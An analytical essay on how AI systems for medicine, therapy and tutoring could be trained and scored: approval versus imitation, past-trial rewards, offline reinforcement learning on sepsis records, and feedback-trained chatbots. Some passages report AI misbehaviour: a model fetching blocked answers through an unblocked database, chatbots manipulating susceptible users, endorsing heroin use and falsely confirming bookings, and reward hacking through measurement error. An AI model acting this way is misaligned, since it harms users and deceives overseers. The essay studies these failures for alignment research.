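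Meta-analyses can also be wrong. LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues (1997), in *Discrepancies Between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials*, compared 19 meta-analyses with 12 later trials of at least 1,000 patients. Across 40 outcomes, the meta-analyses failed to predict the large trial's result 35% of the time. In every disagreement, one method found a significant effect and the other did not, so some of the 35% may be small differences between results that fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

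LeLorier and colleagues treated the large trial as the correct answer. Furukawa, Streiner and Hori (2000), in *Discrepancies among megatrials*, tested this assumption by comparing 289 pairs of large trials on the same question. The results were statistically compatible in 73% of pairs, so large trials agreed with each other about as well as with meta-analyses. An earlier paper, *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials*, also found that large and small studies usually had compatible results.

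*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024) compared smaller trials with much larger ones, which had over 10,000 participants each. The results agreed on average, but smaller trials published before the first very large trial were too favourable, by a factor of 1.05 in the odds ratio. If early trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80, for example, the large trial would typically give about 0.84. An overseer could allow for a bias of that size. It would matter most for treatments with a small benefit, where the bias could account for the whole apparent benefit.

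Without randomized trials, the uncertainty is much greater. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* compared the two kinds of study across 346 meta-analyses. In 35% of them, one kind gave an odds ratio at least twice the other's. The non-randomized studies gave the more favourable result in 65 of those cases and the randomized trials in 56. A reviewer therefore can't correct non-randomized studies by subtracting a fixed amount from the benefit they report.

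An AI reviewer would have done best on errors that published studies already contradicted, such as the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. It could only have reported the lack of good trials on peanut avoidance and psychological debriefing, and in 1997 it would probably have endorsed the mistake about hormone therapy.

### Predicting trials before anyone runs them

An AI that could predict the result of a trial might catch errors of the last kind. Specialists find such predictions difficult. Doctors and funders need a good reason to enrol 10,000 people in a trial, yet only 33 of the 120 very large trials that Kastrati and colleagues examined showed a significant benefit on their main outcome (17 of the 120 aimed only to show that a treatment was no worse than another). Researchers tend to run trials where the answer is in doubt, so this understates what they know about medicine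 in general, but it does suggest that their hopes for a treatment are a weak guide to whether it works.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Vivalt gave language models the plans researchers had registered before running their experiments, and asked the models to predict the size of each effect. She used only results that had become public after the models' training data ended. The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers without access to the web. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecaster who always guessed the average effect in the other papers. Its average squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 that would result from always predicting no effect.

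The model also gave a range for each forecast, and the true results fell inside these ranges about as often as they should have. Effects with wide ranges were harder to predict, so an overseer could approve the practices whose forecasts had narrow ranges and ask for trials of the others.

However, nearly all the experiments that Vivalt studied had positive or negligible effects, and the models rarely predicted harm. Good average accuracy in such a sample is weak evidence that a model would have predicted harm from the Massachusetts mentoring programme. A forecaster that expected every well-meant programme to help a little would also have scored well, but it would have missed the harmful ones.

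Drug trials seem to be harder to predict. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could predict if a drug would do significantly better than its comparison, using trials whose results were not yet public. Simple statistical methods did about as well as language models and sometimes better. Searching for similar completed trials gave the models small and inconsistent gains. The test could only use models that existed before the results appeared, so newer ones may do better.

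### Leaked answers

A prediction test is invalid if the model has already seen the result, so Wang and colleagues searched the web for any early mention of each trial, including press releases, blogs and company accounts. They then checked 50 trials by hand, which took two to four hours and more than 200 pages of reading per trial. They found no leaked results for 49 of them. For the other, the lead investigator had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn months before the official results.

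Models with web access can find answers that researchers have tried to block. Jung and colleagues blocked the published reviews, but DeepSeek V4 Pro had memorized one review's identification number and used it to fetch the text from a database that wasn't blocked. Answers can also leak indirectly. In Gumus's test, agents did better on questions where an earlier edition of the review had reached the same conclusion, even though the current edition was new.

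The most direct test of whether an AI can correct entrenched error would use a model trained only on text from before, say, 1985. No good test of this kind exists yet. A current model is no substitute because its training text includes the later findings. Telling it to reason as if it were 1985 does not remove that information, so its doubts about rhythm drugs would not show that it could have recognized the error at the time.

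Training a model from scratch on old text avoids the worst of the problem but not all of it. Databases contain misdated documents, and later editions of old textbooks include corrections. Developers would normally turn the raw model into an assistant by training it further on answers written by people today, who know which treatments failed. Much less text also exists from before 1985 than a current model learns from, so a poor result might only mean the model was weak.

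The choice of questions can also give away the answer. A researcher who asks about heart-rhythm drugs, hormone therapy and putting babies to sleep on their fronts has already picked out the mistakes. A fair test would mix them with practices that held up. Suppose it covered 100 practices, of which 24 later failed, roughly the share in Herrera-Perez and colleagues' count. A model that doubted everything would catch all 24 errors but also reject the 76 sound practices. A useful model would doubt the 24 noticeably more than the 76.

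Reasoning alone could plausibly have exposed the weak step in the argument for rhythm drugs, but it would have been much less likely to reveal that hormones raise the risk of heart attack mainly in the first year.

### Why approval might beat copying

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to have experts judge an AI's actions instead of having it copy theirs. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he grants that copying is attractive for safety, because a copycat never does anything its user would not do. But problems arise when the AI cannot do what the user does. In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does.

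A standard measure of how badly the robot's behaviour matches the person's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

mismatch = Σ q(a) × ln [q(a) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the person does a, q(a) is the probability that the robot does, and the sum runs over everything the robot might do. If the robot always knocks the blocks over, the mismatch is ln(1/0.05), or about 3. If it ever stacks them slowly, which the person never does, p(a) is zero and the mismatch is infinite, so the robot minimizes the mismatch by always knocking the blocks over.

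A chatbot that imitates a doctor could have the same problem. The doctor usually presses on a patient's abdomen before deciding what is wrong, and occasionally just tells the patient to wait and see. The chatbot can't press on the abdomen, so it should ask the patient to do it and describe what hurts. But doctors seldom ask for that, so the chatbot would imitate them most closely by telling every patient to wait and see.

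Christiano's fallback is to have the AI maximise either the results or a rater's score for how well each action carries out what the person intended. A rater can give a high score to a sensible question from the AI that no doctor would need to ask. Christiano also suggests having the AI copy a person who has an AI's help. In medicine, it could copy the prescriptions of a doctor who reads an AI's review of the evidence before prescribing.

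Asking for approval in advance also discourages deception. An AI can gain by deceiving an overseer who rates results afterwards, but if the overseer rates the plan beforehand, a plan to deceive them scores badly because they disapprove of it now, whatever they might think once deceived. Similarly, a person who takes pride in being honest because somebody they admire values honesty doesn't usually try to win that person's respect with a lie, since they can imagine what the person would think of it. This shows that a mind can work this way, though plenty of people do lie to those they admire.

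It is much less clear how to build such an agent. A capable AI would consider far more plans than any person could read, so developers would have to train a model of the overseer. That model might be wrong in unfamiliar cases. As with MONA, the overseer's understanding would also limit what the AI could do.

### A cardiologist with time to think

Longer reflection could help an overseer who has the evidence but has not worked through it. On MedEvidence, hurried clinicians given the same studies as the reviewers disagreed with them on more than a quarter of the questions. The clinicians would presumably disagree less if they had a year to think, as the reviewers did.

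In debate, one AI argues for an action, another argues against it, and a person decides. This is meant to make better use of that person's time. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a related system for writing clinical guidelines, in which two agents separately rate the certainty of the evidence and a human expert steps in when they disagree. The experts can then convene a virtual committee of eight AI specialists, including a methodologist, a health economist and a patient representative, who each give an independent assessment. These checks should catch careless mistakes. But agents that learned from the same literature may share its errors, and when both give the same wrong rating, the system doesn't call in the expert.

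Suppose a cardiologist in 1985 had a month to decide whether an AI should prescribe flecainide to heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats and no symptoms. An opponent could have cited the 1983 review and the many patients whose heart rhythms had worsened on such drugs. A supporter could have replied that the earlier trials were too small or had used the wrong drugs.

The decision would have depended on where the cardiologist placed the burden of proof. They would have approved the drug if they approved everything that nobody had shown to be harmful, but refused and asked for a trial if they required evidence that any drug given only to prolong life actually did so. Either way, they could hardly have predicted the size of the harm, which surprised even CAST's safety board.

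Requiring proof of benefit would have prevented several of the errors while doing little harm. Accident survivors, for example, lost nothing by going without debriefing. But the rule is too strict to apply everywhere, since Howick and colleagues found high-quality evidence for only 6% of the treatments they examined. It suits treatments for people who feel well better than treatments for people in pain or danger, because people who feel well are not immediately harmed by waiting. Hormone treatment would also have met the requirement unless the proof had to come from a randomized trial.

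### Scoring actions by past trials

In every case where researchers eventually ran a good trial, the result could have corrected an AI that learned from it. A developer can put trial results into the training signal without rewarding the AI for its own patients' results. The score for an action is then its average effect on similar people in trials that finished before the AI acted:

score(x, a) = Y(x, a) − Y(x, c)

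Here x describes the patient, a is the proposed action, and c is the alternative the trial compared it with, such as a placebo. For each of a and c, Y is the average result among similar patients assigned to it.

For a patient like those in CAST, the result that matters is survival. Of the patients on the drugs, 91.7% survived, compared with 96.5% on placebo:

score = 91.7 − 96.5 = −4.8

An AI that prescribes one of these drugs gets −4.8, even if the patient lives to be ninety, the AI picks a patient who was going to live anyway, or it persuades the patient to report feeling well. Nothing the AI does to the patient can change the score, because the score is based on results in other patients. The scheme is a version of MONA in which the approval comes from past trials.

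The AI must not be able to change the inputs, either. If it writes the patient's notes, it could describe the patient so that its favoured treatment scores well, much as the loan model slanted its summaries. So x should come from tests and records that the AI does not control. The AI should also not have treated anyone in the trials. Otherwise its influence on those patients would later raise Y.

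People still have to choose which result to count. If Y were the number of extra heartbeats, flecainide would score very well. Most treatments also affect several things, so somebody must decide, for example, how much relief from hot flashes is worth a small added risk of a blood clot.

They must also decide who counts as similar to the patient. An AI scored on the average for everyone in the WHI's combined trial might have refused hormones to women of 51. The result for women closer to the menopause looked better, but it was too imprecise to show whether hormones helped or harmed them. Narrowing the group can make its members more like the patient, but it also makes the result less reliable.

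### Delay and untested practices

Trials are slow. The LEAP investigators, for example, had to wait until the babies were five. Until the result arrives, the AI can rely only on the profession's judgment. Software can shorten the time between a trial's publication and its effect on the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes agents that autonomously update a meta-analysis of how well people work with AI. An auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of their decisions about which papers to screen in, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers.

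Most of what a teacher or therapist does has never been tested in a trial and never will be. The Reading Recovery trial tested a whole course of lessons, so a developer can use its results to score the decision to enrol a child, but not a hint about a particular word. Short experiments can test some of these smaller steps, as Stanovich and West's did for reading in context. For the rest, the developer has to rely on imitation or expert approval, and any errors that experts share will remain.

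Researchers also have to suspect a practice before they test it. Here the other methods could help, because an AI does not need to be confident that a practice is wrong to show that it deserves a trial. Suppose a model had put the chance that rhythm drugs were as dangerous as CAST later found at only 5%. With 200,000 users a year and one extra death for every 21 of them, the expected toll would be

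200,000 × (1/21) × 0.05 ≈ 480 deaths a year

which is reason enough to run a trial of a few thousand people. A list of common practices ranked in this way would be a good use of imperfect forecasts.

Widespread use of a single AI could make the remaining errors harder to notice. Du Toit and colleagues' comparison of Israel with Britain was informative only because parents in the two countries fed their babies differently. If all those parents had followed the same chatbot's advice, there would have been no difference to study.

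## Rewarding the AI for outcomes

Trials will never cover most of what doctors, teachers and therapists do, so approval based on past trials leaves large gaps. Rewarding the AI for outcomes could fill some of these gaps, because every patient and pupil eventually has some result, and those results can contain information that no expert has. But a result also reflects everything else that happened to the person, and an AI rewarded for it can increase its reward by influencing the measurement.

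### Learning from patients instead of radiologists

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a system that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much worse knee pain than other patients, and differences in X-ray grades explain little of the gap. Earlier research therefore pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

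In 2021 American researchers tested another possibility, that the standard grades overlook real damage. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict how much pain each patient reported in that knee, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. They tried it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades narrowed this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's scores narrowed it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

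A model trained to imitate radiologists would have missed what they missed. The network was still a poor guide to any one person's pain, because it explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees (the grades explained 10%). The researchers also could not tell which features of the X-rays it used. When they removed every Black patient from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did, compared with about 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size.

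The network was trained to predict patients' pain and was not rewarded for changing it. It never treated those patients, so it could not improve its accuracy by influencing them, but it also could not learn which treatments would help. The researchers calculated that using the network's scores instead of the grades could double the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement, from 11% to 22%, but they had no evidence on whether those patients would benefit. An AI can learn whether patients benefit only from what happens after treatment, and those results are easy to misread.

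### Knee operations without the surgery

*A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues, 2002) tested a keyhole operation that surgeons were performing more than 650,000 times a year. In studies without a comparison group, about half the patients reported less pain afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned 180 patients in Houston to rinsing of the joint, rinsing plus trimming of damaged tissue, or a placebo operation. For the placebo, the surgeon made three small cuts, asked for the instruments and splashed salt water to imitate the sound of rinsing, but put nothing into the joint.

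Two weeks later, about 14% of the placebo patients and 13% of the others guessed that they had had the placebo, so the pretence had worked. After two years, average pain on a scale from 0 to 100 was 51.6 in the placebo group, 53.7 after rinsing and 51.4 after trimming. Nearly all the patients were men and 44% of those eligible declined to take part, so the trial alone could not establish that the result held for all patients.

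A Finnish trial called FIDELITY tested a related operation, in which surgeons cut away the torn part of the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. It took 146 people aged 35 to 65 whose cartilage had torn through wear. Surgeons looked inside every knee with a small camera, then either removed the torn tissue or pretended to. Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues (2020), in *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear*, report the results after five years:

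| Measure | Real operation | Placebo operation |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and quality of life (0–100, higher is better) | 56.4 → 84.3 | 52.8 → 84.6 |
| Knee function (0–100, higher is better) | 60.2 → 83.7 | 60.1 → 85.8 |
| Pain after exercise (0–10, lower is better) | 5.8 → 2.0 | 6.1 → 2.2 |
| Satisfied with the knee | 78% | 84% |

An AI surgeon rewarded for improvement on the first measure would earn about 28 points for each real operation (84.3 − 56.4). Removing the cartilage produced none of that improvement, since the placebo patients improved at least as much. Some patients would have recovered anyway, because people tend to seek surgery when their pain is at its worst. Both groups also followed the same exercise programme and believed they might have had the operation.

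An AI that tried surgery on some patients and exercise on others could compare the results, but the patients would know which treatment they had received. Sihvonen and colleagues point out that people who hoped for surgery and did not get it may be less satisfied with their care. The AI could therefore receive more reward for surgery and learn to prefer it, even though a sham operation would have satisfied its patients equally well.

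The ten-year results suggest possible harm. HealthDay's *Partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* (2026) reports that the surgical group now scored 9.4 points worse than the placebo group on the first measure, and that arthritis had progressed in 81% of the surgical group and 70% of the placebo group. A knee replacement or similar major operation had followed in 12% of the surgical group and 4% of the placebo group. The evidence of harm is weak, because only about eight people in the surgical group and three in the placebo group had those operations, and the 9.4-point difference is smaller than the 15.5 points the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

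BASK, an association of knee surgeons, objects in its *Summary Statement to Guardian Article* (2026) that FIDELITY excluded people with injuries or a truly locked knee, who it believes benefit most clearly. This is a fair limit on this trial, but Teppo Järvinen, one of the FIDELITY investigators, told MedicalResearch.com (2026) that two other randomized trials had found surgery had no meaningful advantage over exercise for younger patients with more sudden tears either. American surgeons still perform the operation nearly 800,000 times a year, according to *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy for a Degenerative Meniscus Tear Is Not Cost Effective*, so an AI that imitates them would recommend it too.

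### The AI Clinician

Hospitals hold millions of records of treatments and their results, and a developer can train an AI on those without letting it experiment on anyone. This is offline reinforcement learning. The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician of 2018, which recommends doses for sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, maintain that it showed how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations from intensive care data. They built it as follows:

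1. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and sorted each period into one of 750 states, according to blood pressure, laboratory results, age and other facts.
2. They sorted the treatments into 25 combinations, from five levels of fluid through a drip and five levels of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.
3. For each state and treatment, they used the records to estimate how likely a patient was to move to each other state in the next period.
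4. They gave +100 points for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who died, then worked backwards to find the treatment with the best expected score in every state.

In simplified form, the last step uses

value of treatment a in state s = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (value of the best treatment in s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a patient in state s who gets treatment a moves to state s′.

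In records from 128 other hospitals, the developers estimated the value of the AI's doses at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. A score of 100 would mean that every patient survived, so by these estimates the AI's doses would have prevented well over half the deaths. That would be an astonishing gain in a field where, as the developers noted, attempts to find new treatments had failed for a decade or more.

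In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that a policy of giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions the developers built. They rebuilt the system from its published description. In one patient, blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while the rebuilt model recommended no treatment. They did not have the original code, and they used different patients and one-hour periods, so the original may not have made this mistake. But the high score for giving no drugs comes from the developers' own results.

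Confounding could explain much of it. Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, who die more often, so heavy treatment is associated with death in the records. The AI's 750 states are too coarse to separate a patient who is getting worse quickly from one who is stable.

The way the developers tested the AI made the problem worse. Nobody had treated patients by the AI's rules, so they estimated its results from patients whose doctors happened to act as it would have:

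weight of a patient = Π (chance that the AI picks the dose given / chance that the doctor picks it)

where Π means multiplying over all the decisions in the patient's stay. If the AI would almost never have given one of those doses, the patient's weight falls close to zero. Suppose the AI and the doctor agree on 80% of decisions, independently of each other. Over 18 four-hour periods, they agree throughout for only 0.8¹⁸, or about 2% of patients. Jeter and colleagues argue that an AI can do well on such a test by differing from the doctors in the hardest cases. Those patients' deaths still count against the doctors but hardly count against the AI.

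Rare treatments are another problem for AI rewarded for outcomes. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a warning that such systems may recommend dangerous treatment for the sickest patients. Suppose doctors gave the usual dose to 1,000 desperately ill patients, of whom 500 survived, and an unusual dose to three, who all survived. An AI that picks the dose with the highest recorded survival rate will recommend the unusual one, which an AI that imitates doctors would hardly ever use.

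### Attempts to correct for severity

Hospital records also leave out what doctors were trying to achieve. When a patient is dying, doctors and relatives may agree to stop the drugs and keep the patient comfortable. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that sepsis records do not label these decisions. An AI rewarded for outcomes could learn from such records to withdraw vasopressors from patients who need more of them according to guidelines. An AI that imitates doctors could make the same mistake, because doctors made those decisions deliberately.

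*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how an apparent gain over doctors can disappear. Rhee trained offline systems on data from 44,894 South Korean stroke patients to choose drugs that prevent further clots. The main reward was based on patients' disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). By a standard evaluation method, the AI beat the doctors by 0.0069 points. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse in the first days, the AI's lead rose to 0.0101, and the probability of so large a result by chance was only 0.02%.

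Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from their condition on arrival, before treatment. This alone explained 70% of the variation in the results. He replaced the main part of the reward with

reward = −(actual disability − predicted disability) / 6

The AI now gets 1/6 of a point when a patient expected to reach 4 recovers to 3, and nothing when a mildly ill patient does as well as expected. In principle, this correction should not change which drug looks best, because the choice of drug doesn't affect the patient's condition on arrival. But after Rhee corrected both parts of the reward, the AI's lead fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. When disability was measured after a year, the lead fell from 0.0133 to slightly below zero.

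Rhee treats the correction as a stress test because it may also remove some real benefit, perhaps a quarter. His data come from one country's registry. But he also found that a cruder method, used in some well-known studies, exaggerated the AI's value by a factor of 5 to 131. Claims that such systems beat doctors by 10% to 32% therefore need much better evidence.

Developers have responded by keeping the AI closer to what doctors do. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tries to balance imitating doctors, which ignores results, against pursuing the best estimated results, which leads toward treatments that the records cannot verify. The language model writes its explanation only after it has selected a treatment, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence the choice. The system scored higher than the doctors on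 patients it had not trained on, but this is again an estimate from old records. The AI Clinician's developers had said that their system needed testing in clinical trials.

### Training on users' ratings

A chatbot trained on feedback from its own users, such as a thumbs-up, can influence the people whose responses it learns from, which an AI trained on old records cannot do. This feedback is free and immediate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what such training does to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers picked out the conversations with the best and worst ratings and trained the model to produce more replies like the best and fewer like the worst.

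Within a few rounds, the model was giving harmful advice. In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful and rated the model highly if it supported them. One user, a chef who had survived an overdose, was considering a small dose of heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model told him it was a great idea. In another setting, the model helped users make bookings and learned to tell them that a booking had succeeded when the booking system had failed.

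The researchers then made most of the simulated users sensible and gave the model short notes about each one. Even when only 2% were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. In one example, a man who kept losing his temper asked for help. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his courage and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him his staff and family were to blame and his wife should be more submissive.

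The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiments don't measure how many real people would do the same. They do show that a model can learn during training to identify such people, if they exist and something in the conversation distinguishes them from other users. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could miss the problem. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and offensive language.

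One setting involved the kind of multi-step plan that MONA is meant to prevent. A transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine. The model encouraged this, the patient skipped the dose and felt wonderful, and the good mood raised the ratings of later replies. Myopic training would have removed the reward for this plan but not for agreeing with the chef.

### Why a good rating is not a good result

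People like to have their opinions confirmed, and they usually give a rating before any harm appears. The transplant patient would have felt fine for some time while the risk to the organ grew. Users also cannot see everything an AI does, so someone given a false booking confirmation has no reason to be unhappy until they arrive at the restaurant and learn that there is no booking.

Even without manipulation, rewarding the AI for high ratings would reward it for treatments that do nothing, as it would have with debriefing. In FIDELITY, 84% of patients in the placebo group were satisfied with their knees.

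Williams and colleagues tried two remedies for the manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from one form of deception to another. It stopped inventing bookings and began to talk people out of making them, for instance by dwelling on how tiring subtitles would be at a film festival.

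### Whether a better measure removes the incentive

A developer could reward an AI therapist for something closer to the client's real interests, such as whether a former heroin user is still off the drug after a year. Encouraging the chef would then cost the AI reward. But any such measure is imperfect:

measured result = real benefit + error that the AI can influence + luck

An AI rewarded for a measured result gains as much from raising the score through measurement error as from raising it by helping the client, so training favours whichever is easier. If the measure is a questionnaire, the AI can persuade clients to overstate how well they are doing. If it is a drug test, the AI can discourage clients from attending when they would fail. Deaths are much harder to misreport, but the AI could still improve its results by favouring healthier patients.

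Better measures therefore tend to shift the incentive to cheat rather than remove it. They can still be worthwhile, because the remaining ways of cheating may be harder or less harmful. For example, a user who is talked out of going to a film festival is harmed less than one who travels there without a ticket, though this harm is also harder for a developer to detect. The incentive disappears only if the AI cannot affect the error, or if its reward does not depend on the people it treats.

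### AI therapists and tutors

Rewarding an AI therapist for its clients' recovery would be a large change from the methods described so far. TherapyGym rewarded skills on a professional rating scale. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, used preferences instead. They surveyed 335 people who had experienced mental health problems, and 63% put empathy first among the qualities they wanted in a therapist. The researchers then trained several versions of a model and had simulated patients compare their replies:

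| Training | Comparisons won on empathy | Comparisons won on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety together | 77.6% | 62.6% |

Training the model only for empathy, the quality that patients most often put first, made it much more empathetic but less safe than a model trained for both empathy and safety. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each reply preferred a later version, trained on six qualities, to the original model, but they agreed on which reply was better overall only slightly more often than chance. Nobody measured whether any of these models helped patients recover.

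Therabot's developers measured patients' symptoms in the randomized trial that compared their chatbot with a waiting list. Beikzadeh and colleagues add that users rated their relationship with the chatbot about as highly as people rate theirs with human therapists. The debriefing trials are a reason to give the symptoms more weight than these ratings. The trial did not use its results as a reward, so it gave the chatbot no incentive to influence them.

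Developers of AI tutors can easily use test scores as a measure, but it matters whether the tutor helps the pupil during the test. Suppose one tutor readily gives answers. Its pupils get 90% of their exercises right with its help and 50% of a later test right without it. Pupils of a second tutor, which gives only hints, get 70% and 65%. The first tutor would earn more reward if the developer used the exercise scores, and the second would if the developer used the later test. As with Reading Recovery, the developer would also have to test pupils again after a year or more. A tutor that could predict the test questions would earn more reward by drilling pupils on those and neglecting everything else.

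### What random assignment can fix

The knee and sepsis examples share a problem that random assignment solves. Instead of rewarding an AI for how much its patients improve, a developer can randomly assign some people to the AI and others to ordinary care, and use

reward = average result with the AI − average result with ordinary care

Natural recovery and severity of illness then affect both averages about equally. In FIDELITY, the gain was 28 points, but this kind of comparison gave an adjusted difference of 1.7 points in favour of the placebo.

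The price is a very large number of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9% at the usual threshold for significance, each group needs

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500 people

That may be feasible for comparing two complete systems, but not for testing each of the AI Clinician's 18,750 combinations of state and treatment. Reinforcement learning on deaths would therefore have to rely on much noisier comparisons.

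Random assignment does not prevent manipulation either. If an AI therapist persuades its clients to say that they feel well, they will score higher than the comparison group, and the difference will look like a benefit. Someone independent of the AI therefore has to measure the results, preferably without knowing who received which treatment. In FIDELITY, neither the assessors nor the patients knew, but clients of an AI therapist would know, which makes it more important to use measures that do not depend on their opinion, such as hospital admissions or days at work. The AI should not be able to write or edit those records.

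### Following everyone for long enough

Late follow-up catches harm that early measures miss. In FIDELITY, the difference in symptoms was negligible after five years and clearer after ten. Late follow-up also makes some tricks less effective, since a client's good mood at the end of a conversation is unlikely to last a year. But the AI's results could look better if dissatisfied people dropped out, so the developer has to count everyone who started and trace as many as possible. The Finnish researchers traced 133 of their 146 patients.

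Averages can also hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Suppose an AI therapist raises the wellbeing of 98 clients by one point each and lowers that of two susceptible clients by 20. The average change is

(98 × 1 − 2 × 20) / 100 = +0.58

so the AI still earns a positive reward. The developer could look separately at vulnerable groups and at the worst results. Williams and colleagues note that models usually know nothing about the paid raters who grade their answers, and so cannot tailor replies to a particular rater's weaknesses. Withholding personal notes from an AI therapist would offer clients some of the same protection, although a therapist who knows nothing about a client is also less useful.

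A more cautious option is to leave outcomes out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a finished system. But if a developer tests many versions and keeps the one with the best score, it may choose one that happens to manipulate its clients. The AI Clinician's developers chose it from 500 versions because it had the best estimated results, then checked it on data from separate hospitals. A final check on new people helps to screen out versions that scored well by chance, but it will catch a manipulative version only if it uses a measure that the AI cannot influence.
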